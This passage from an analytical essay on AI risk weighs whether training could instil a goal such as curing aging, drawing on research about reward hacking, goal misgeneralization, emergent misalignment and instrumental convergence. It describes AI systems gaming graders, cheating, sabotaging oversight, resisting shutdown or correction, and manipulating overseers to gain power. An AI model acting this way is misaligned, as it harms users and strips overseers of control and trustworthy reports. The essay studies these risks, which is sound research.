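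They also devised a way to measure this tendency. Programmers can often write the same Python code as either a "list comprehension" or a "for loop". The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward comprehensions and the company's leaders prefer loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The "grader gap" is the share of comprehensions the first copy writes minus the share the second copy writes. If the shares were 80 percent and 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points in the graders' favor. The gap would be near zero if neither party's preferences affected the model's code, and negative if the code followed the leaders' preferences.

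When Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of o3 from a training run without safety training, the gap grew as training went on. The model's preferences between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. Its beliefs about what graders rewarded affected whether it kept the promise far more in the late version than in the early one. To check the method, they also applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

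These versions of o3 were not finished products, and safety training might have reduced the gap. It might also have taught the model what graders want to see. Developers could usefully run the same kind of test on a medical system by leading one copy to believe that graders reward impressive trial results while the company wants honest reports of harm, and another to believe the reverse. If both copies reported harm equally often, that would be much better evidence of caring than anything either copy said about its values.

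### Why rewarding behavior does not settle the goal

Developers can write down a goal in a minute, but what a modern AI pursues comes mostly from training. Training by reward scores the system's behavior and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score depends on what the system did or appeared to do, not directly on why, so training can't distinguish between two motives that lead to the same behavior.

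Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* describes two rules that a question-answering system might learn. The intended rule is to answer honestly and accurately, and the unintended one is to work out what the judge believes and give answers the judge will think are correct. Suppose a judge asks 1,000 questions about drug trials and is right about 970 of them. An accurate system that follows the intended rule gets 970 good ratings, while one that follows the unintended rule gets all 1,000. The judge's mistakes would therefore lead training to favor the unintended rule. A panel that rechecked some answers would help, but the system could then learn what convinces the panel. In a similar case, a robot being trained to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping.

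One objection is that "tell the truth" is a simpler rule than "model the judge", so a system might learn it first and never switch to gain the extra 30 points. Cold Takes replies that telling the truth about open-ended questions isn't very simple either, and that a capable enough system would probably learn the more complex rule to get the better score. This seems plausible for a system that trains for a long time with fallible judges. But the essay deliberately assumes that developers take no special measures against the problem, and it doesn't estimate how often systems would learn the unintended rule.

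The essay also compares training with evolution. Natural selection favored people who had more descendants, but most people don't make having descendants their overriding aim. They want things like status and pleasure, and many use birth control. The comparison shows that a process can select consistently for one thing and produce minds that want another. It is less useful for estimating how likely this is in AI training, because developers can check the results partway through and change their method, and evolution involved no such correction.

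The reward in Cold Takes' example is slightly wrong. Even when the reward is right, a system can learn a goal that fits its training but diverges from the intended one in new situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Some well-known demonstrations date from 2022. Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. They also trained an agent to open chests with keys. In new levels with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Rohin Shah and colleagues trained an agent to harvest trees where trees were abundant. It learned to chop as fast as possible, which led to deforestation elsewhere.

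Researchers built a program to detect pneumonia in X-rays, and it learned to recognize which hospital had taken the picture. An AI working on aging could make a similar mistake with a biomarker. If every treatment in its training that lowered a certain protein also made people healthier, the AI would earn the same reward whether it aimed to lower the protein or to improve health. An AI that learned to lower the protein might then choose a drug that does so but damages the heart.

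Thorstad points out that the agents in the 2022 experiments were very simple. A language model has learned from text about nearly every subject, so he thinks it is much less likely to confuse keys with chests, and GPT-4o readily explained to him why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He is probably right that broad training rules out many crude errors. But his evidence from GPT-4o has the same limitation as before, because a model that can explain the mistake may still make it. In a wider critique of arguments about power-seeking, he also says that no known example comes close to the degree of misgeneralization needed for an AI to disempower humanity. The newer experiments with language models are still far from that, but they involve goals and values that a model can describe well.

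### Training on one kind of bad behavior

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security holes. Afterwards, the model often gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

OpenAI researchers repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then gave it 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Incorrect advice in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, but correct advice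 did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. The ordinary model suggests freelance work first, while the model trained on incorrect car advice first suggests robbing a bank.

The effect doesn't require large models or consistently bad data. Wang and colleagues report that Edward Turner and colleagues got misaligned answers about 40 percent of the time from a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while 99 percent of its answers stayed coherent. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments with GPT-4o, mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health answers in the training data were subtly wrong, although insecure code had to make up 75 percent of the coding data. That should worry anyone training a medical system on a literature with many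 mistakes. But the wrong answers in the experiment came from a model instructed to give them, and doctors' honest mistakes may have a weaker effect.

Emergent misalignment also appeared when the researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores. They rewarded inaccurate answers without showing the model any bad answers to copy. A score carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so they infer that broad misalignment may be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it internally. When they instead let models learn to cheat on real coding tasks, the models didn't become misaligned on the 44 prompts, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

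Wang and colleagues think the explanation lies in "personas" that a model learns during its initial training on internet text, which includes villains, swindlers and sarcastic advisers as well as helpful experts. Training on bad advice could strengthen the personas that tend to give it, along with their other behavior. To look for such personas, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features, they identified 10 that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad advice.

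Later work partly supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four publicly downloadable models. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some other features become less active in misaligned models and that turning them back up can restore good behavior.

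It is still odd that a model should become harmful in general when it only needs to learn to give bad advice about car maintenance. According to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. This may be because the narrow solution requires the model to distinguish cars from other topics, while a general shift toward harmful advice lowers the training error without that distinction. Zhang and colleagues tested whether different training schedules would produce a narrower solution in a model learning to give risky financial advice. None of the schedules they tried let the model learn the advice equally well while behaving meaningfully better elsewhere. They tested only this one narrow task, and other methods might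 still find a narrower solution.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far 822 test prompts were from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation, and had another AI judge how "evil" the answers were after fine-tuning. Prompts farther from the fine-tuning data generally drew less evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model that had simply switched to an evil character should have been evil more evenly, and the pattern disappeared when they prompted models to act as an evil character. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5 percent, even though the content stayed the same.

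The correlation is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the noise. Their AI judge also agreed only moderately with human ratings. But the effect of format is hard to reconcile with a single internal switch for evil. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further and reports that emergent misalignment is brittle, and that some of it may reflect quirks of the datasets and tests. Together, these results suggest that bad behavior spreads unevenly, mostly to situations that resemble the training. If so, for a system that both designs molecules and advises patients, bad training data about patients might harm its general conversation much more than bad data about molecules would.

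### Training on good behavior

The evidence so far suggests that a little good training can change a model's behavior much as a little bad training can. If only bad training had this effect, the cure would be at a serious disadvantage. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code on secure code, and after about 120 examples, almost all of the misalignment on their 44 prompts had gone. Correct health advice, though from a different field, worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* also reports very fast recovery at first, but after the data was normalized without changing its content, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. The recovery may therefore be less secure than it first appears. It is also easier to return a model to earlier good behavior than to create that behavior.

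Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to produce good behavior in a more ordinary training run. They replaced 5 percent of the usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations, and rewarded 15 traits such as honesty, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk. They compared the resulting model with one trained for the same amount on only the usual data. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations and significantly worse on 3. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher.

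They also ran a version in which all the added conversations were about health. This model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and cheating. On one set of impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. That is a large improvement from health conversations alone, but 0.400 is still a poor score. In preliminary results from a smaller student project at Harvard, *Some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, training on bioethics also improved answers about environmental policy.

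What is rewarded seems to matter more than the topic of the conversations. Rewarding the good traits significantly improved results on 7 of 10 representative evaluations, but when the OpenAI team used the same conversations and rewarded only general helpfulness, none improved significantly. The good behavior was also fairly durable. After further training on bad medical advice, the model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a comparison model. But the comparison model had not been through this stage of reinforcement learning, so a long period of almost any such training might have had some of the same effect.

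Anthropic's experiments suggest that training on examples of good conduct is not always enough. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 situations in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means and chose not to. The situations closely resembled the tests, yet misbehavior on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, misbehavior fell to about 3 percent. The researchers got a similar improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. They prefer this set because it differs so much from the tests. Training on cases like the tests had improved the test results without improving behavior on separate audits.

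They also warn that a model trained on documents about its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, might memorize the text without internalizing it. Such a model could understand good values without caring about them, so a model's ability to recite them is poor evidence that it has them.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a paper from Anthropic by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), two models went through identical fine-tuning on good behavior but learned different values, because they had earlier read documents describing different sets of principles. The examples fit more than one set of values, so they didn't determine on their own what the models learned. But developers could influence the outcome by explaining beforehand what the examples were meant to teach, which wasn't possible with the agent that ran past the coin.

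### Whether the cure is harder to instill

Nobody has tried to give a very powerful AI a lasting goal of curing aging, and hopefully nobody will try it with extinction. Experiments can still show whether the training itself favors one goal over the other. Instilling the exact goal looks about equally hard for both. A group that wanted extinction would also have to train the system by rewarding behavior, and many goals would fit that behavior. The system might learn to please the group, or to write frightening plans without caring whether anyone carried them out. When Wang and colleagues amplified the strongest misaligned feature in GPT-4o, the model wrote in the style of a comically evil character. That is worrying, but it isn't a single-minded pursuit of human extinction, since a villain who wants to rule people would need to keep some of them alive.

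Training a system to roughly hold either goal also seems possible. Bad behavior in one field can spread to others, and so can good behavior. The cure also benefits from the effort Ngo mentioned, since far more people will work toward it than toward extinction. This supports the claim that people could direct an AI toward a cure at least as easily as toward deliberate mass killing, even though the cure takes more care to state.

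A near miss can do more harm, however, when the intended goal is a cure. Let q be the chance that training instills the intended goal, and h the chance that a slightly wrong goal turns out to be harmless. A developer who aims at a cure then causes a catastrophe with probability (1 − q) × (1 − h). If q is 0.9 and h is 0.95, that is 0.5 percent. If h is only 0.2, it is 8 percent, sixteen times as high, even though the goal is no harder to instill. A group that aimed at extinction with the same q would also miss a tenth of the time, but its misses could hardly be worse than the outcome it intended. The training experiments are mostly about q. The value of h depends on what a capable system would have reason to do with a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended.

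## Why very different goals can lead to the same harmful means

An AI with the goal of curing aging needs computers, electricity and enough time to finish before anyone switches it off. So does an AI with the goal of calculating digits of pi, or of killing everybody. If a slightly wrong version of the goal of curing aging leads to a catastrophe, it will probably be because it creates the same needs as goals that have nothing to do with medicine.

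*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gave an early and influential version of this argument. Omohundro argues that, without special precautions, a robot that only plays chess will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. He calls these tendencies "drives" because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He expects advanced systems to improve themselves, act rationally, keep their goals unchanged, avoid fooling themselves with counterfeit success, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

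Bostrom's 2012 list of five shared means overlaps with this one, and all five would be useful to an AI bent on curing aging.

| Shared means | How it would help with the cure | How it could hurt people |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | Trials take years, and a system that is off can't finish them | The AI has a reason to stop anyone from shutting it down |
| Keeping its final goal | If developers retrained it to work on crops, it would do less about aging | It has a reason to resist correction, even when its goal is wrong |
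| Thinking better | It could choose better experiments and learn more from each | It could change itself in ways nobody has tested |
| Better technology | It could measure living cells without killing them | Some of the same tools might work as weapons |
| More resources | It could test more drugs at once | It could take power, land and hospitals that people need |

Bostrom allows that helping people might be the best way to get these things. An AI that depends on nurses, volunteers and power station workers has good reason to treat them well. But he warns that an agent calculating pi would change its behavior at once if it came to expect more digits with humanity gone than with humanity cooperating. Several years of good conduct from a medical AI would therefore be weaker evidence about its goal if it needed people's help throughout.

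### Harm without hostility

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the problem as "not malice, but indifference". People who dam a valley for electricity usually have nothing against the mice living there. The mice drown because nothing in the plan depends on keeping them alive. An AI could harm people in the same way. The website adds that such an AI would prefer plans that are fast and reliable and leave few decisions to anyone else.

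An AI whose purpose is to cure people can still be indifferent to them, because a goal can mention people without requiring them to be alive and well. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) gives the example of minimizing human suffering, which a world without people would achieve perfectly. "Prevent all deaths from aging" has the same defect, since nobody would die of aging in that world either. An AI that had learned to lower a certain protein in blood samples would need the samples, but might not need healthy patients.

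If the AI instead wanted as many people as possible to live long and healthy lives, killing them would defeat its purpose, though it might still treat them badly in other ways. So the kind of mistake in the goal matters as well as its size. If the goal were wrong about how much exercise people should take, the AI could still have a strong reason to keep them alive. It would have no such reason if the goal were right about everything except whether the patients had to survive.

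### Having a use for power and seizing it

Power, in this debate, is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whichever of them one turns out to want. Most of the things on Bostrom's list are forms of power or ways to get it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims about it that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: there are things, such as power, that would make a wide range of final goals more likely to succeed.
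- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people try to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people wouldn't enjoy it, not just because they expect to fail.

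In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow similarly distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal was to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop advanced technology first.

A natural reply is that a superintelligence could get power with much smaller drawbacks than a person would face. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that the drawbacks are small already assumes something about the agent's desires. This seems right for drawbacks such as time away from a favorite activity, but it is less convincing for the risk of failure, which should fall as an agent becomes more capable, whatever it wants.

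Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists and the table above are good evidence for Goal Realization. To infer Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, we also need to know what else the agent values and what downsides the attempt would have. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires that the agent would accept the loss of everything people value as one of those downsides.

### A theorem about staying switched on

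Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace intuition with proof. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent making choices over time, in which the agent's actions move the world between a finite number of states. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determining how much later rewards count.

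Each policy has a record of how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits given less weight. The agent's options in a given state are all the records available from there. A system that is off and can never restart has only one option, to remain off. Multiplying each state's weighted visits by its reward and adding up the results gives the policy's value.

They then define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. In symbols, the power of state s is

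((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state that lets the agent choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two.

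This average depends on which reward functions are included, and Turner and colleagues wanted a result that doesn't depend on that choice. So they looked at permutations of a reward function, which reassign its values among the states.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down, which leads to one end state, or stay on and choose among three others. It will remain in its end state forever, and it cares only about the reward there. The rewards 9, 5, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states, one to each, in 24 ways. Shutting down is best in the 6 cases where the shutdown state gets the 9. In the other 18, or 3/4 of the total, staying on is best because the agent can then reach the state with the 9.

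The result is the same if the four rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four end states require staying on, so staying on is best with probability 75 percent. If staying on led to 999 end states instead of three, that probability would be 99.9 percent.

The general proof uses the same idea without counting every case. Suppose that two actions lead to separate parts of the world, and that the options after one include a copy of the options after the other, with the states relabeled. Swapping the labels turns any reward function that favors the smaller set of options into one that favors the larger set, so the smaller set is favored in at most half of the permutations. A related result is that agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time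 tend not to end up in any one final state. They therefore tend to avoid shutdown, which is a state they can't leave. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favor escaping the ghosts, even though most of them don't resemble the game's normal score.

Keeping options open doesn't have to be destructive. Turner and colleagues point out that optimal policies also tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it leaves fewer options. Killing everyone would close off many options too, including every future in which people are alive.

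### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not show that an agent that stays on will hurt anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents who care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't yet understand formally if, when or why seeking power tends to disempower other agents. Their proofs also cover only optimal policies in finite worlds, and even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments.

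Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. According to Clark, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to a broad class of other decision-makers in 2022, and Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent with some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark notes that the 2023 result comes from analysis, not an experiment. Turner has warned that trained policies do not optimize reward, so theorems about optimal agents may not apply to trained ones.

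Trained goals needn't resemble random draws either. Suppose developers want a system to design a treatment and then switch off, and training makes shutdown the most rewarding end state nine times out of ten. If the four rewards are random the rest of the time, staying on is best with probability 0.1 × 3/4, or 7.5 percent, instead of 75 percent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

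Thorstad accepts the mathematics but makes three objections to using it as an argument for catastrophe. The first is that avoiding shutdown is different from trying to disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't show that an AI would try. An agent with more power in Turner's sense is simply better placed to achieve its goals, which might include saving the whales.

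In his next objection, Thorstad imagines developers replacing the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 end states and staying on still has three, a random agent in the small example will prefer Dreamland with probability 1,000/1,003, or 99.7 percent. Either developers can solve the shutdown problem by telling AIs about Dreamland, or a sensible AI will recognize that Dreamland's states are all much the same. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but anyone who gives it can't keep predicting what an AI will do by counting states.

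This seems a strong objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't affect Omohundro's original argument. An AI with the goal of curing patients would avoid Dreamland, however many states it has, because no patient gets cured there. It would avoid shutdown for the same reason. Predicting this requires knowing something about the AI's goal, and once we know that, counting permutations adds little to the prediction.

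Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its actual values, not on permutations of them. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he assigns to these two actions would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations in which he does something terrible, without making him any more dangerous. Likewise, he thinks a superintelligence would need much less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

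He is right that we can't tell from the permutations what training will produce. But his optimism also depends on training, since a system could reach the moral conclusion he describes and not act on it.

### If the goals really were random

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that the desires of a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, would be a random sample from all possible desires. He gives each possible world a random degree of appeal to her. Each world's appeal has the same average, is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and is independent of the others. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, so she is no more likely to prefer gathering resources than leaving them alone.

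This is consistent with the figure of 3/4 for staying on, because the agent in that example could pick its favorite among three end states if it stayed on. If chance picked for it, and the rewards came from a symmetric distribution, staying on would be better only half the time. Having more possible results gives the agent an advantage only if it can choose among them.

Gallow does find three biases:

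- Sia somewhat prefers acts that leave less to chance. An act that could lead almost anywhere has an expected value close to the average, while one with a predictable result is more often very good or very bad. In his illustration with three acts, the chances of being chosen are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.
- In many simple cases she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them, because her future self will then make choices that suit her present self.
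- She tends to prefer acts that allow more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, and each of the ten is equally likely to be her favorite, she waits with probability 9/10.

Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, better thinking, better technology or more resources. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play, because most of the possible plans begin that way. Gallow concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support the idea that extinction is the default result of building a superintelligence. He also warns that an act can be very unlikely despite a bias toward it. People picking a number up to a billion rarely choose 500,000,000, even though they choose it more often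 than 456,034.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney finds somewhat more truth in instrumental convergence. He models agents with random preferences among final outcomes, which they reach through a tree of choices and chance events. An agent has more power in one position than in another if the first lets it bring about a wider range of probability distributions over those outcomes.

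In the simplest case, an agent in the stronger position can do everything it could do in the weaker one, and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent in this case is more likely than not to choose the stronger position, although some agents won't care. If the stronger position widens the range of outcomes the agent can bring about in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it. Such an agent would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach that position.

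On Tarsney's account, survival usually counts as power. A living agent can always do nothing, which Tarsney suggests has roughly the same result as being dead. Gallow's framework doesn't give this answer because it lets its hypothetical agent, Sia, care about how a result comes about. Sia can therefore distinguish living idly from dying, and may prefer to die. Tarsney's assumption is probably more accurate for an AI that only wants people cured, though Gallow's would fit better if the AI also cared about the methods it used.

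Real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, and in those cases power may not predict much about what an agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that likes three outcomes equally and hates one prefers A, because it is certain to get an outcome it likes there but has only a 5/6 chance in B. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers B, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no ranking by power can cover every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose.

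The problem mostly disappears if the agent could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. None of these agents could be in a better position than that, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be most informative about AIs with a good chance of getting such power, and less informative about AIs in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope to control everything and trying is dangerous. Even an AI with a good chance might not try if it already expected a very good outcome or if the attempt would require giving up too much.

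His results support Goal Pursuit for random agents in some situations, but they don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He says he hasn't argued that real AIs will have anything like random goals. Also, one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. If a group of friends would all accept any pizza one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. An AI and its developers could similarly both gain power from a medical discovery, although they couldn't both have the final say over whether the AI stays on.

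### Whether a moderate amount would do

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects to the idea that acquiring extreme levels of resources would promote almost any goal. To promote a goal is, roughly, to make it more likely to succeed, and Sharadin asks what baseline this should be measured against. Sharadin rejects the obvious baseline, the agent doing nothing, because it can't account for cases where doing nothing is the best way to get what one wants. After rejecting two other baselines, Sharadin concludes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative.

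Extreme resources promote almost any goal better than no resources at all. But an AI would rarely have to choose between everything and nothing, and people could make sure of this by guaranteeing it a basic income. It would be much more worrying if an AI preferred extreme resources to a moderate amount. For many goals, though, the extra resources don't help. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

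Sharadin's argument works well against the claim that nearly every goal calls for extreme resources, but less well for the goals that started this debate. An AI trying to free all 8 billion people from aging could use far more than a moderate number of laboratories and factories, and each addition would probably let it finish sooner. The argument shows that the size of the goal matters, so it is more reassuring about small goals, such as getting a stick of gum, than about curing everyone of aging.

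### An argument from the off switch

Clark tries to avoid the dispute about random goals. Many goals require the AI to keep running until it finishes. If people can stop it or change its goal, they might, which lowers its chance of success. Suppose an AI has an 80 percent chance of curing aging if nobody interferes, and its overseers have a 5 percent chance of ending the project for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as a change of government. Its chance of success falls to 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 percent, and the same calculation would apply if its goal were to make paperclips.

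The argument doesn't depend on how likely each goal is, but it does assume, among other things, that the AI expects no benefit from its overseers' corrections. Suppose they would catch enough dosing errors to raise its chance of success from 80 to 88 percent. The same 5 percent risk of a pointless interruption would lower that to 83.6 percent, which is still better than the 80 percent it would have without overseers. Clark accepts this and says that an AI uncertain about its goal may also prefer to defer to people. In medicine, where even experts are often wrong, an AI would have to be very confident to see no value in being checked.

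Clark calls the basic claim "nearly analytic" once all its conditions are in place, meaning it almost follows from the definitions. He also says it shows that an AI has an incentive, not what the AI will do. The AI might comply, make itself indispensable, influence its overseers or remove them, depending on the drawbacks of each option. So this is another argument for Goal Realization, though a fairly clean one, and the step to Goal Pursuit again depends on those drawbacks.

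His more original point is about goals that require people to be alive and well. Such a goal rules out killing everybody, but it may not rule out manipulating the few people who can turn the system off. If there are 1,000 overseers in a population of 8 billion, they are one person in 8 million, so harming them hardly changes the sum of everyone's welfare. The goal would protect the overseers' control if it forbade manipulation outright, or if it counted losing control of the system as a harm to everyone. Otherwise people might get their cure but lose the ability to switch off the system that provided it, which many wouldn't consider safe even though it isn't extinction.

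### Goals as large as curing aging

Treating everyone for aging would take years and a great deal of equipment, and people could interrupt it at any point. An AI with that goal would therefore find it useful to keep running and gain resources, whether or not its developers got every detail right. This is even more true of an AI told to create abundance, because there is no obvious point at which people have enough, and abundance requires the energy and materials that an AI would want for other purposes.

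Usefulness alone doesn't make an AI willing to disempower people. Thorstad describes two ways it might become willing. It might care far too little about human disempowerment, or it might care a good deal but value its goal so highly that success would outweigh the harm. Suppose an AI considers humans losing control as bad as losing 30 billion years of healthy life, and thinks each year of delay in curing aging means losing 5 billion such years. It would seize control to finish eight years sooner, which would gain 40 billion years, but not to finish four years sooner, which would gain only 20 billion. If its goal covered only a trial with 2,000 volunteers, and each lived another 1,400 years, the total gain would be 2.8 million years, so seizing control would never be worthwhile.

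This gives a rough way to think about h, the chance that a slightly wrong goal turns out to be harmless. A near miss ends in catastrophe through these shared means only if three conditions hold: much more power would help achieve the goal, the AI is able to get that power, and nothing else it cares about outweighs the benefit. If the probabilities of these conditions, each assuming the ones before it, were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the chance of catastrophe after a near miss would be 18 percent, and h would be 0.82. For an AI that could certainly get the power and had few scruples, the probabilities might be 0.9, 1 and 0.9, and h would be only 0.19. Instrumental convergence is a good reason to set the first probability high when the goal is as large as curing aging. The other two depend on how capable the AI is and what its training has taught it to care about.

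## Whether most plans that would work are dangerous

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, thinks much of the danger would remain even if an AI wanted nothing. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he imagines all the plans, written in some formal language, that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal. One is picked at random, with shorter plans more likely to be chosen. He thinks that pressing a button to carry out this plan would kill everyone "with very high probability".

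Bensinger's example of such a hard goal is building a fast computer emulation of a human brain. A plan that achieves something so hard usually involves gaining knowledge and technology that could also do great harm. He also applies instrumental convergence to the plan itself. No matter who or what wrote it, a plan is more likely to work if it includes steps to gather resources and remove threats, such as people who could build a rival AI.

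John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, applies the idea to medicine in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which paraphrases a conversation with him. Suppose developers build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, make it as honest as they can, and ask it for a plan to cure cancer. Most conceivable plans don't work, and most of those that do involve gaining power. Most ways of gaining power are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan can easily violate some of them. The oracle therefore has to find a rare safe plan among a huge number of unsafe ones. Wentworth thinks the problem lies in how hard this search is, and that people mistakenly look for it in the AI that makes the decisions.

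If he and Bensinger are right, a group that sincerely wants a cure could cause a catastrophe with a machine that has no motives. How likely this is depends on how rare safe plans are.

### Counting the safe plans

Suppose a plan that cures aging is safe only if it also meets ten conditions, such as getting every subject's consent, leaving the food supply alone and letting people stop the project. If half of the plans that work meet any given condition, independently of the others, then (1/2)¹⁰ of them, or 1 in 1,024, meet all ten. With 20 such conditions, about one in a million would meet them all.

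The dialogue considers the obvious remedy of reading the oracle's plans and rejecting the unsafe ones. If 1 plan in 1,024 is safe, a reader would go through 1,024 plans on average to find a safe one. Worse, a reader who approves every safe plan but also mistakenly approves 1 percent of the unsafe ones would approve about ten unsafe plans for each safe one.

These numbers depend heavily on the conditions being independent, and they probably aren't. A plan that asks for consent is probably also more likely to leave the food supply alone, because both choices come from the same sort of thinking. Suppose half of the plans meet the first condition, and a plan that has met every condition so far has a 90 percent chance of meeting the next. The safe share is then 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19 percent. If every plan that met the first condition also met the rest, the safe share would be 50 percent.

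The way plans are generated can matter even more. Suppose a system has learned from the medical literature, and 95 percent of its proposals are ordinary research, meaning laboratory work followed by trials with volunteers. If an ordinary plan meets each of the ten conditions with probability 0.99, it meets all ten about 90 percent of the time. The other 5 percent of proposals are unusual plans, of which 1 in 1,024 is safe. About 86 percent of all proposals are then safe.

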